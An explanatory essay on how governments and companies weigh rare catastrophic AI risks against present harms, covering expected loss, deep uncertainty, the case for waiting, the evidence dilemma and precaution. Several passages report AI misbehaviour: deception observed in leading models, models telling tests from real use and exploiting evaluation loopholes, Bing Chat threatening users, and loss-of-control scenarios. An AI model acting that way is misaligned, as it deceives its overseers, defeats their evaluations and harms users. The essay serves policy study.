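# How institutions weigh low-probability catastrophic AI risks against near-term harms

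## What is being weighed: rare disasters, present harms and limited resources

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and some researchers think it could also cause a disaster at least as bad as a world war or a severe pandemic. Institutions that deal with AI must divide limited money, staff and political attention between present harms and a possible disaster. These institutions include governments, regulators, international bodies such as the United Nations, standards bodies (which write technical rules for products and organisations), and the companies that build the most capable AI systems (known in the industry as frontier models).

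Few institutions have much to spare. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts from every region of the world, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. A ministry with three people who understand the technology can assign them to fraud or to AI-assisted weapons, but probably not to both. The usual argument for leaving disasters until later is that they are too uncertain. Officials often gave the same reason for putting off preparation for pandemics and nuclear accidents, even though these were known dangers.

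### Present harms, catastrophes and existential risks

Near-term harms are harms from AI that are already occurring or are expected within a few years, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and sexual abuse. The United Nations panel found that AI-generated child abuse material and deepfakes (fabricated images or video of real people) now circulate more often online, and that women and children suffer most from them.

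Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or severely harms very many people, but from which the world could still recover. An AI model that gave a novice enough help to make and release a dangerous pathogen would create such a risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out such help.

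Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard AI example is loss of control, in which AI systems begin operating outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it.

Writers do not reliably distinguish the last two terms. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, called this perhaps the most confusing aspect of the public debate. Writers also disagree on how bad a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, whose threshold the Council on Foreign Relations discusses in a blog series, thought ten million deaths were clearly enough and ten thousand clearly too few, and left the range between them vague. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. RAND (2024),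 an American research organisation that assessed these risks for the US government under a 2022 law, gave no number in its basic definition, which refers to serious harm to civilisation worldwide. Two people worried about "catastrophic AI risk" may therefore mean events that differ eightyfold in size.

People in the field often sort these dangers into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, but these are poor labels. The AI-assisted pathogen is usually called a long-term concern, yet companies were already testing for it in 2025. Bias in hiring or policing is a standard example of a near-term issue, yet nobody expects it to disappear in ten years. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes both criticisms and adds that the labels imply judgements, since "near-term" can suggest that the people who care about an issue are short-sighted, while "long-term"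 lets the speaker claim foresight.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) split the distinction between near-term and long-term AI issues into four questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Current technology can have distant effects. For example, an algorithm in use today could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. "Near-term harms" is still a useful name for harms that are happening now or soon, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the harms are small or brief.

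A low-probability, high-impact event is one that seems unlikely in any given year but would cause very large losses. Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe fits that description. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from nearly zero to values too high to be called low.

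Much of this disagreement comes from different views of AI, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) groups into three. People who see AI as a "mirage" think it is overhyped and worry about fraud, premature deployment and wasted capital. Those who see it as a "normal technology" compare it to steam or electricity and expect trouble mainly from how fallible institutions adopt it. Those who see it as an "autonomous power" think today's systems may be early versions of far more capable ones that could escape human control. An official who holds this last view has no reason to classify loss of control as unlikely.

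### Expected loss

The simplest way to compare a rare disaster with a steady harm is by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a certain kind of AI-enabled attack had a 1% chance of happening in any year and would kill 500,000 people, its expected loss would be 0.01 × 500,000, or 5,000 deaths a year. If some other use of AI killed 2,000 people every year, the attack would be two and a half times as big a problem by expected loss alone, even though it would kill nobody in 99 years out of 100.

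An official who stopped there would have skipped most of the hard questions.

The estimate of 5,000 depends on the 1% probability. If the true chance is below 0.4%, the ranking reverses, because 0.4% of 500,000 is 2,000. The 1% might come from a long record of similar events, or it might be the middle value of a few experts' guesses. If those guesses ran from 0.01% to 5%, the expected loss could be anything from 50 to 25,000 deaths a year. The calculation looks the same either way. Even a long record may be too short. Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Five Neglects* that a century of data is too little to estimate accurately how often a once-in-50-years hurricane occurs. The "certain" 2,000 may be uncertain too. For AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery, Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe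 they are.

Present harms and future disasters can also differ in who bears the loss. A death toll doesn't show whether the deaths fall on everyone or on one group. The United Nations panel found that many current AI harms fall disproportionately on people who were already disadvantaged. The victims of a future disaster might be anybody, including people not yet born, but present citizens elect the politicians who regulate, as Berger and colleagues observe. Berger and colleagues also describe towns near St. Louis that built levees to protect themselves, which pushed floodwater onto their neighbours, who then built levees too. A company that releases a dangerous model is in much the same position as the first town to build a levee, because most of the possible loss would fall on outsiders.

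Reversibility also matters. A regulator can withdraw a biased hiring tool and order compensation, but Grey and Segerie stress that nobody can learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe. Comparing risks by expected deaths per year accounts poorly for this difference. Berger and colleagues put the yearly odds of an impact by an asteroid of the size that may have wiped out the dinosaurs at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. If the impact killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 80 to 160 deaths a year, so human extinction would rank far below the hypothetical harm that kills 2,000.

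Even with perfect estimates of both losses, an institution still needs to know how much of each its money would prevent. If $100 million would cut the yearly chance of the attack from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 500 expected lives a year. If the same money would halve the certain harm, it would save 1,000 lives a year and be better spent there, even though that problem is smaller. But if the money could halve the chance of the attack, it would save 2,500 expected lives a year and be better spent on preventing the attack. Economists account for this in their fuller method, expected utility, by comparing policies. For each available policy, they list the possible outcomes and weight the value of each by its probability under that policy, then pick the policy with the highest total.

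Institutions can usually spend money on reducing risk in more than one way. The Federation of American Scientists breaks risk into threat × vulnerability × consequence, so a government worried about AI-assisted pathogens could restrict access to the most capable models, fix weak points in laboratories, or stock its hospitals. Institutions have overestimated the benefit of spending on some risks and underestimated it on others. In the 1970s, toxic chemicals seeped into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, and public alarm pushed the federal government to relocate residents and spend massive sums on waste sites. Berger and colleagues argue that no conclusive evidence ties the waste to lasting health problems, and that the money could have reduced risk much more elsewhere. They think institutions spend too little on asteroid defence because people focus on the tiny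 probability and forget the size of the loss.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

All of this arithmetic needs a probability. A roulette player knows the exact one, and a car insurer with millions of past claims has a close estimate. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed keeping the word "risk" for such calculable cases and calling the rest "uncertainty". Analysts now use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how to estimate them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it somewhat more broadly, to also include disagreement about how the system works and how to value the possible outcomes.

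AI catastrophe seems to meet all these conditions. The mirage, normal-technology and autonomous-power camps disagree about how the technology will develop, so they assign different probabilities to catastrophe. They may also value outcomes differently. Bristow and colleagues find that researchers who focus on extinction tend to consider the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while those who focus on present harms tend to prioritize the worst-off.

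People can assign probabilities even under deep uncertainty. Berger and colleagues suggest testing a hunch against a simple lottery. Someone who gives a flood a 10% chance, for example, would ask whether it seems as likely as a ten-number wheel landing on one particular number. This makes the estimate more careful, but it is still a guess. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, concluded that deep uncertainty leaves the classical expected-utility framework "of limited value" even for climate change, which is known to be under way. As with the 0.4% above, the calculation can still show how low a probability would have to be to change the decision, and people who cannot agree on an exact figure may agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

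### What "too uncertain" can mean

Someone who calls an AI catastrophe too uncertain to prepare for may mean that the event is improbable, that its probability is unknown, or that no useful action is available. People switch between these claims without noticing, and each needs a different reply.

Anyone who calls a catastrophe improbable should give at least a rough estimate of its probability. Improbability alone doesn't justify doing nothing, since a small chance of a huge loss can outweigh a smaller loss that is certain. Small yearly chances also add up. If each year is independent, a 1% annual chance comes to almost 10% over a decade and about 40% over fifty years.

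A catastrophe whose probability is unknown could be likely as well as unlikely. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. People sometimes take this kind of remark for a forecast, but it gives no probability. Policymakers can try to learn more, but they then face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early on weak evidence, they may entrench useless or harmful rules, and if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants policymakers to ask of any proposal whether decisive evidence is likely to arrive while they can still change course.

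The claim that "no useful action is available" concerns what people can do about an event, whatever its likelihood. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". His reason was that nobody had yet set foot on the planet, so nobody could work on the problem productively. Such claims can go out of date, and by 2025 companies were running tests and adding safeguards against at least some of the dangers. People can also make such claims because they have considered too few options. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of homeowners on floodplains, most of whom thought only of technological fixes and overlooked insurance, warning systems and changes in land use.

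Mixing up the three claims has confused at least one well-known debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two researchers who shared Bostrom's concern, replied that his argument had never assumed the systems would arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now and how tractable it was. If so, a survey of arrival dates could not have settled their disagreement.

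Most of the debate about what institutions should do is between three positions. Advocates of waiting want institutions to delay costly measures until evidence demonstrates the risk. Advocates of precaution argue that the size of the possible loss justifies action now, even if its probability is low or unknown. Others want to address near-term harms first, arguing that people are already suffering from them and that officials assigned to hypothetical disasters are not available to help.

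## The case for waiting until a risk is demonstrated

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for waiting in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a normal technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades. They want governments to act in the meantime, but they object to drastic restrictions on who may build or publish AI systems if the aim is to prevent a disaster that nobody has shown to be possible.

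### Why there may be time to learn

A new AI method changes little until companies build products on it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories and reorganise the work. Change is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero played chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but over more than two decades, because safety limited how much real driving each version could do.

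If AI spreads this slowly, a dangerous flaw should appear in some minor task before anyone trusts the system with an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it followed the order too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything important. This process could miss a system that behaves well in minor tasks and badly in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a system's internal workings and using other AI systems to detect deception.

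Research may also show that a danger doesn't exist. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected uncertainty about a path that was already fixed, and further measurements showed that the asteroid would miss. Any money spent on deflecting it before then would have been wasted. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They include catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. They do not include nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether one will happen in the next decade.

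### What early restrictions can cost

A government that acts before it understands a danger may restrict the wrong thing. In the 1990s the US government worried that encryption would help criminals hide their messages. It controlled exports of encryption software, proposed building in permanent access for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan present this history as a warning about AI in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A rule that made AI models useless for finding software flaws could go wrong in a similar way, because defenders would lose a tool for repairing their systems while determined attackers trained their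 own models.

Early rules can also commit regulators to categories that later make no sense. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", although one insurer uses it to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such examples are not arguments against regulation. They want rules that allow for differences between tasks and for tasks that don't exist yet.

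Another worry is that people can imagine any number of disasters, and preventing them all could cost more than it saves. Suppose each would cost 10 to prevent and 1,000 if it happened. If one in 50 is real, preventing all 50 costs 500 and avoids a loss of 1,000. If only one in 500 is real, preventing them all costs 5,000 and avoids the same loss. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI won't be the last digital technology with both beneficial and dangerous uses. A government that restricts each new one because of what it might do would keep gaining power over what citizens may build, publish and research. They therefore ask anyone who proposes drastic controls to say where the controls would stop.

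Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Examples are requiring licences to build models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These policies may appeal to people who expect a superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the danger instead comes mostly from people and companies using AI for their own ends, concentrating AI in a few hands makes the danger worse. It also creates single points of failure. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in an AI model could do similar damage if most applications depended on that model. Outside researchers would find it harder to look for such flaws, because only a few companies' employees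 would have the access needed.

The controls would also be difficult to maintain. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to stop AI from spreading would have to keep extending its controls, and if they failed anyway, a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

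This is a serious argument against licensing and bans, but the history only partly supports it. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed was much narrower, and the encryption controls were temporary. In both cases people reversed or limited the overreach. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a lasting expansion is older. Terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about the growth of FBI surveillance.

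Narayanan and Kapoor ground these practical objections in the principle that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't rule out precaution, but in the 2026 essay they set a higher bar for measures that respond to an anticipated harm, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. An emergency decree that banned the release of a model because criminals might misuse it would meet all three conditions and so need the strongest justification.

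### What to do while waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm without trying to predict exactly where it will come from. This approach, which they call resilience, includes making harm less likely after a shock and limiting the damage if harm occurs. For cyberattacks, it could mean paying people to report software flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences. For AI-assisted biological attacks, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call many such measures "no regret" policies because they would be useful however AI develops. One exception is wider access to open models, which might spread power and strengthen defences but, they acknowledge, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

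Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. Researchers know little about how criminals and hostile states use AI, and the main databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, which cover some kinds of incident and miss others. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research funding, mandatory reporting of failures, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They distrust calculations that multiply a guessed probability of AI catastrophe by the harm it would cause, so they prefer gathering better information to making those estimates more elaborate.

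This programme works only if somebody carries it out. In 2025 slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." A year later, he and Kapoor were less confident. They called governments' record on resilience underwhelming and, in the United States, blamed decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. They also warned that governments that failed to invest in resilience might be forced into the drastic measures they opposed. A government that neither restricts AI nor prepares for accidents and attacks is deferring action rather than following their advice.

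By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had started a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced the lab, sorts opinions on a two-axis chart by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing professions and institutions at all costs. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously, and the three writers think too few do.

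Kapoor and colleagues keep much of the 2025 view in this version. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. The main difference is in how they treat rapid progress. The 2025 essay allowed that AI might come to automate AI research (recursive self-improvement), but it predicted a gradual shift and held that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impacts. In the 2026 statement, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and make measuring recursive self-improvement a research priority, to get early warning of its effects. In a reassuring first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

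### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who accept all these warnings about early rules still face the other half of the evidence dilemma, the risk of waiting too long. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio led and 96 experts contributed to, accepted that early measures might prove unnecessary, but warned that waiting could even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI capabilities suddenly leapt ahead. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess.

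The 2025 report mentioned two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. Under one, new evidence of a risk triggers safeguards that a company or government has agreed on in advance. Under the other, a developer has to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the company can carry on under the first arrangement but has to hold the model back under the second.

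How much evidence to require was already in dispute. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that any "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. It also called on policymakers and researchers to produce more evidence through testing, monitoring, incident reports and studies of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar language that year when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

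Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to withhold it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are also much harder to study than others. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot makes openly racist statements, for example, but not whether it shows subtler bias in how it describes people. A good safety record can also make warnings easier to neglect, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

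Casper and colleagues also looked at who had demanded more evidence in the past. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer made a similar argument against action on climate change. They noted that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but a particular request for evidence may still be reasonable. For example, it would have been right to ask for more evidence before trying to deflect YR4.

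In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They concede that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing information and usually cost much less. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Companies might object that this information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if it did, it would be because the evidence had persuaded policymakers.

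Both sides largely agree on the need to gather more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "evidence-seeking policies", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended several kinds of policy that generate evidence because current evidence is limited. The report counted careful analysis and the history of technology as evidence, along with experiments. The two sides still disagree about whether to restrict AI itself before that evidence is available.

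Requiring demonstrated harm before acting can delay action on near-term harms as well as future disasters. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who dismissed rules on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination.

### When waiting is cheaper

A calculation shows when postponing a costly restriction is worthwhile. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of being real and, if real, will cause a loss of 1,000 unless someone prevents it. Prevention costs 10. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, so spending 10 on prevention now looks worthwhile.

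But a government can also wait and see whether the danger is real. In 98% of cases it isn't, and the government pays nothing. In the other 2%, waiting can end in two ways. Let q be the chance that the disaster strikes before anyone learns that the danger is real. The loss is then 1,000. Otherwise, with probability 1 − q, the government learns in time and pays 10 for prevention, which still works. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

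0.02 × [1,000q + 10(1 − q)] = 20q + 0.2(1 − q).

If warning always comes in time, q is 0 and waiting costs 0.2 on average, one-fiftieth of the cost of acting now. Economists call the saving of 9.8 the option value of waiting. At a q of 0.25, waiting costs about 5, half as much as acting. Waiting and acting cost the same when q is about 0.49, and waiting costs 20 if the disaster always comes first. A government could therefore reasonably wait even with a 40% chance of learning too late, provided it trusted the other figures.

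Those figures change if other people's arguments are right. Waiting would never be the more expensive choice if early restrictions did enough damage to raise their total cost from 10 to 20, or if better hospitals and backup systems cut the possible loss from 1,000 to 500. Raising the cost of late prevention from 10 to 100 would lower the break-even value of q only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.44. Raising the possible loss to 10,000 would lower it much further, so that waiting would be cheaper only if q were below about 0.05.

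For given costs and odds, then, the dispute is about whether a warning will come in time. For YR4, a timely warning was almost certain, because astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and needed only more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI also implies a low q, because they expect institutions to adopt the technology slowly and small failures to come before large ones.

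The case for waiting may not hold for every AI danger, because capabilities can advance unexpectedly and tests can miss them. Work on the 2025 International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out the next month, OpenAI shared results from a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test. Many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought such a result was out of reach. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were increasingly distinguishing test settings from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

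Slow adoption gives little protection against deliberate misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites before defenders caught up. Society could absorb those attacks and learn from them, but a pandemic might be the first clear proof that AI can help a novice make a pathogen capable of causing one.

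AI adoption may be faster than the argument assumes, even where errors can do serious harm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption was advancing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

A government also needs time to act on a warning. If it learns of a danger two years before the disaster but takes three years to pass and enforce a law, the result is the same as if it had never known, so q must also cover that case. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt the US government's ability to legislate, which is a reason to expect a higher q in the United States. q would fall if legislators agreed beforehand on how to respond to particular evidence.

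## The case for acting on the size of the possible loss

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability, so its signatories could disagree about the odds and still agree that the possible loss was large enough to justify action.

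### Expected loss in lives and dollars

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, had argued along these lines about many kinds of disaster in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He defined a catastrophe as an event that people think very unlikely but that would cause harm so great and sudden that it would look like a break with everything before it. He proposed comparing the expected loss with the cost of prevention. A Project Syndicate essay published a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami made this comparison for tsunamis. If one that kills 250,000 people strikes once a century, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons for coastal residents would have cost much less than any reasonable estimate of that loss.

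US agencies compare deaths with costs by putting a money value on small reductions in the risk of dying. They study, for example, how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the United States by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.99%. With 340 million people and $10 million per statistical life, the cut is worth

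0.0001 × 340,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $340 billion.

The programme would save 34,000 lives on average, and a government that accepted these figures should buy it at any price below $340 billion.

The least certain figure is the reduction in extinction risk of 0.01 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much any programme reduces this risk, and a guess could easily be a thousand times too high, in which case the programme would be worth $340 million. The starting level of risk doesn't appear in the calculation, but it affects how believable the reduction is. The programme would have to remove only a thousandth of a 10% risk, but all of a 0.01% risk.

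The $340 billion estimate also depends on valuing a death in a catastrophe that kills many people the same as a death in an isolated accident, and on the benefit arriving now. If the benefit arrived in ten years, a 7% annual discount rate would reduce its value to about $173 billion. Counting foreigners or future generations would raise the estimate.

Cheap prevention can be worthwhile even when the expected loss is small. The 80 to 160 expected deaths a year from a giant asteroid amount to an annual loss of $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. According to the Project Syndicate essay, NASA was then spending $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids.

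### When the rarest disasters matter most

Some dangers have a worst case so rare that it hardly affects the average, just as the possibility of a three-metre adult hardly affects an estimate of average height. With wars, however, a few of the largest account for a great share of all war deaths. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed or fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. If losses ten times as large are only five times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step before.

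In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes should raise the probability analysts assign to extreme ones. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve of unknown width. Analysts have to estimate the width from limited past observations, and the true width may be larger than their estimate. When they average over all the widths that fit the evidence, extreme outcomes are more likely than on any single bell curve of known width. More data reduces this effect, but disasters are too rare to provide much of it.

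Each further loss also hurts more as people get poorer. In Weitzman's model this harm grows exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability falls much more slowly, so far enough into the tail the harm always wins. Taken literally, the expected harm would be infinite. Weitzman prevented this by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies, and tying that minimum to λ, the value society puts on its own survival. His "dismal theorem" is then

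E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞.

M is how much consumption people would give up today for one more unit in the future, and E is its average over all possible futures. The formula means that this average rises without limit as λ, the value placed on survival, rises. A cost-benefit analysis of such a danger can therefore depend mostly on λ, which nobody knows. In one illustration, Weitzman set λ at about 1,000 times present consumption and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe at 0.5%. Under those assumptions, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe.

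Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than other possible catastrophes, but he included "runaway computer systems" among the others. In his model, vagueness about the probabilities fattens the tail of the distribution, making extreme outcomes more likely. A poorly understood danger therefore deserves more weight than a well-understood one with the same central estimate. This counts against dismissing a danger as too uncertain to act on, and against treating a tiny, vague probability as zero, as analysts often do. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using their orbits and a record of past collisions, but nobody has comparable data for advanced AI.

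The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, namely that the tail is extremely fat and that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in a 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus thought real societies would tolerate a tiny chance of extinction if preventing it were ruinously expensive. He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies, and that if nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies.

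Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Nordhaus used the same kind of preferences in his own climate models, so Weitzman argued that any absurd results they gave in extreme cases only showed how much the standard conclusions depended on arbitrary choices. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two economists disagreed less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities a policymaker should consider at all.

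Philosophers call the problem behind Nordhaus's asteroid Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promise. Unless Pascal's disbelief grows as fast, expected value will eventually favour handing over the wallet. Anyone who described a terrible enough catastrophe could sway a government that reasoned this way. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 100 trillion future people has an expected value of 100 lives, which could outweigh a programme that was certain to save 50.

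One reply to the Pascal's mugging objection is to limit how large the loss can get. At $10 million per statistical life, the US population is valued at $3.4 quadrillion, so cutting the risk of everyone's death by one in a trillion is worth $3,400. A government that counted only its own citizens would therefore have little reason to spend much on a threat that improbable.

Another reply is to set a probability floor, below which an institution ignores a danger. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that covers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year. Weitzman considered such cut-offs arbitrary. With a floor of 1 in 1,000 a year, officials would also ignore a danger with a 1-in-2,000 annual chance, even though it would have about a 5% chance of happening within a century. The floor should at least apply to the probability over the whole period in which the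 danger lasts.

People routinely insure against risks smaller than 1%, so someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% isn't open to the objection made against Pascal's wager, that it lets enormous stakes outweigh a tiny probability. The same objection can still apply to a single grant or rule, which may change that 1% by a minute amount.

### Precaution against the worst case

Many environmental laws and treaties apply the precautionary principle when probabilities are unknown. Under the cautious version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found this version sensible but objected to stronger ones that require action against any possible harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he called the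 principle incoherent because there are risks on every side and precautions create their own. A strong version would forbid releasing an AI model that might help someone design a pathogen, but it would also forbid withholding the model, because patients might die whom it could have helped to cure. Precautions have harmed people in practice, for example after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein proposed a narrower alternative, which was to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. His reasons were that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and that some dangers have no known probability.

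Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers a rule for dangers with no known probability. The rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and option B will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, maximin favours B. If you knew that A had a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100, you might reasonably choose A.

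The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be credible. This requirement in effect sets a minimum probability without specifying a number, and it excludes far-fetched threats like the one in Pascal's mugging.

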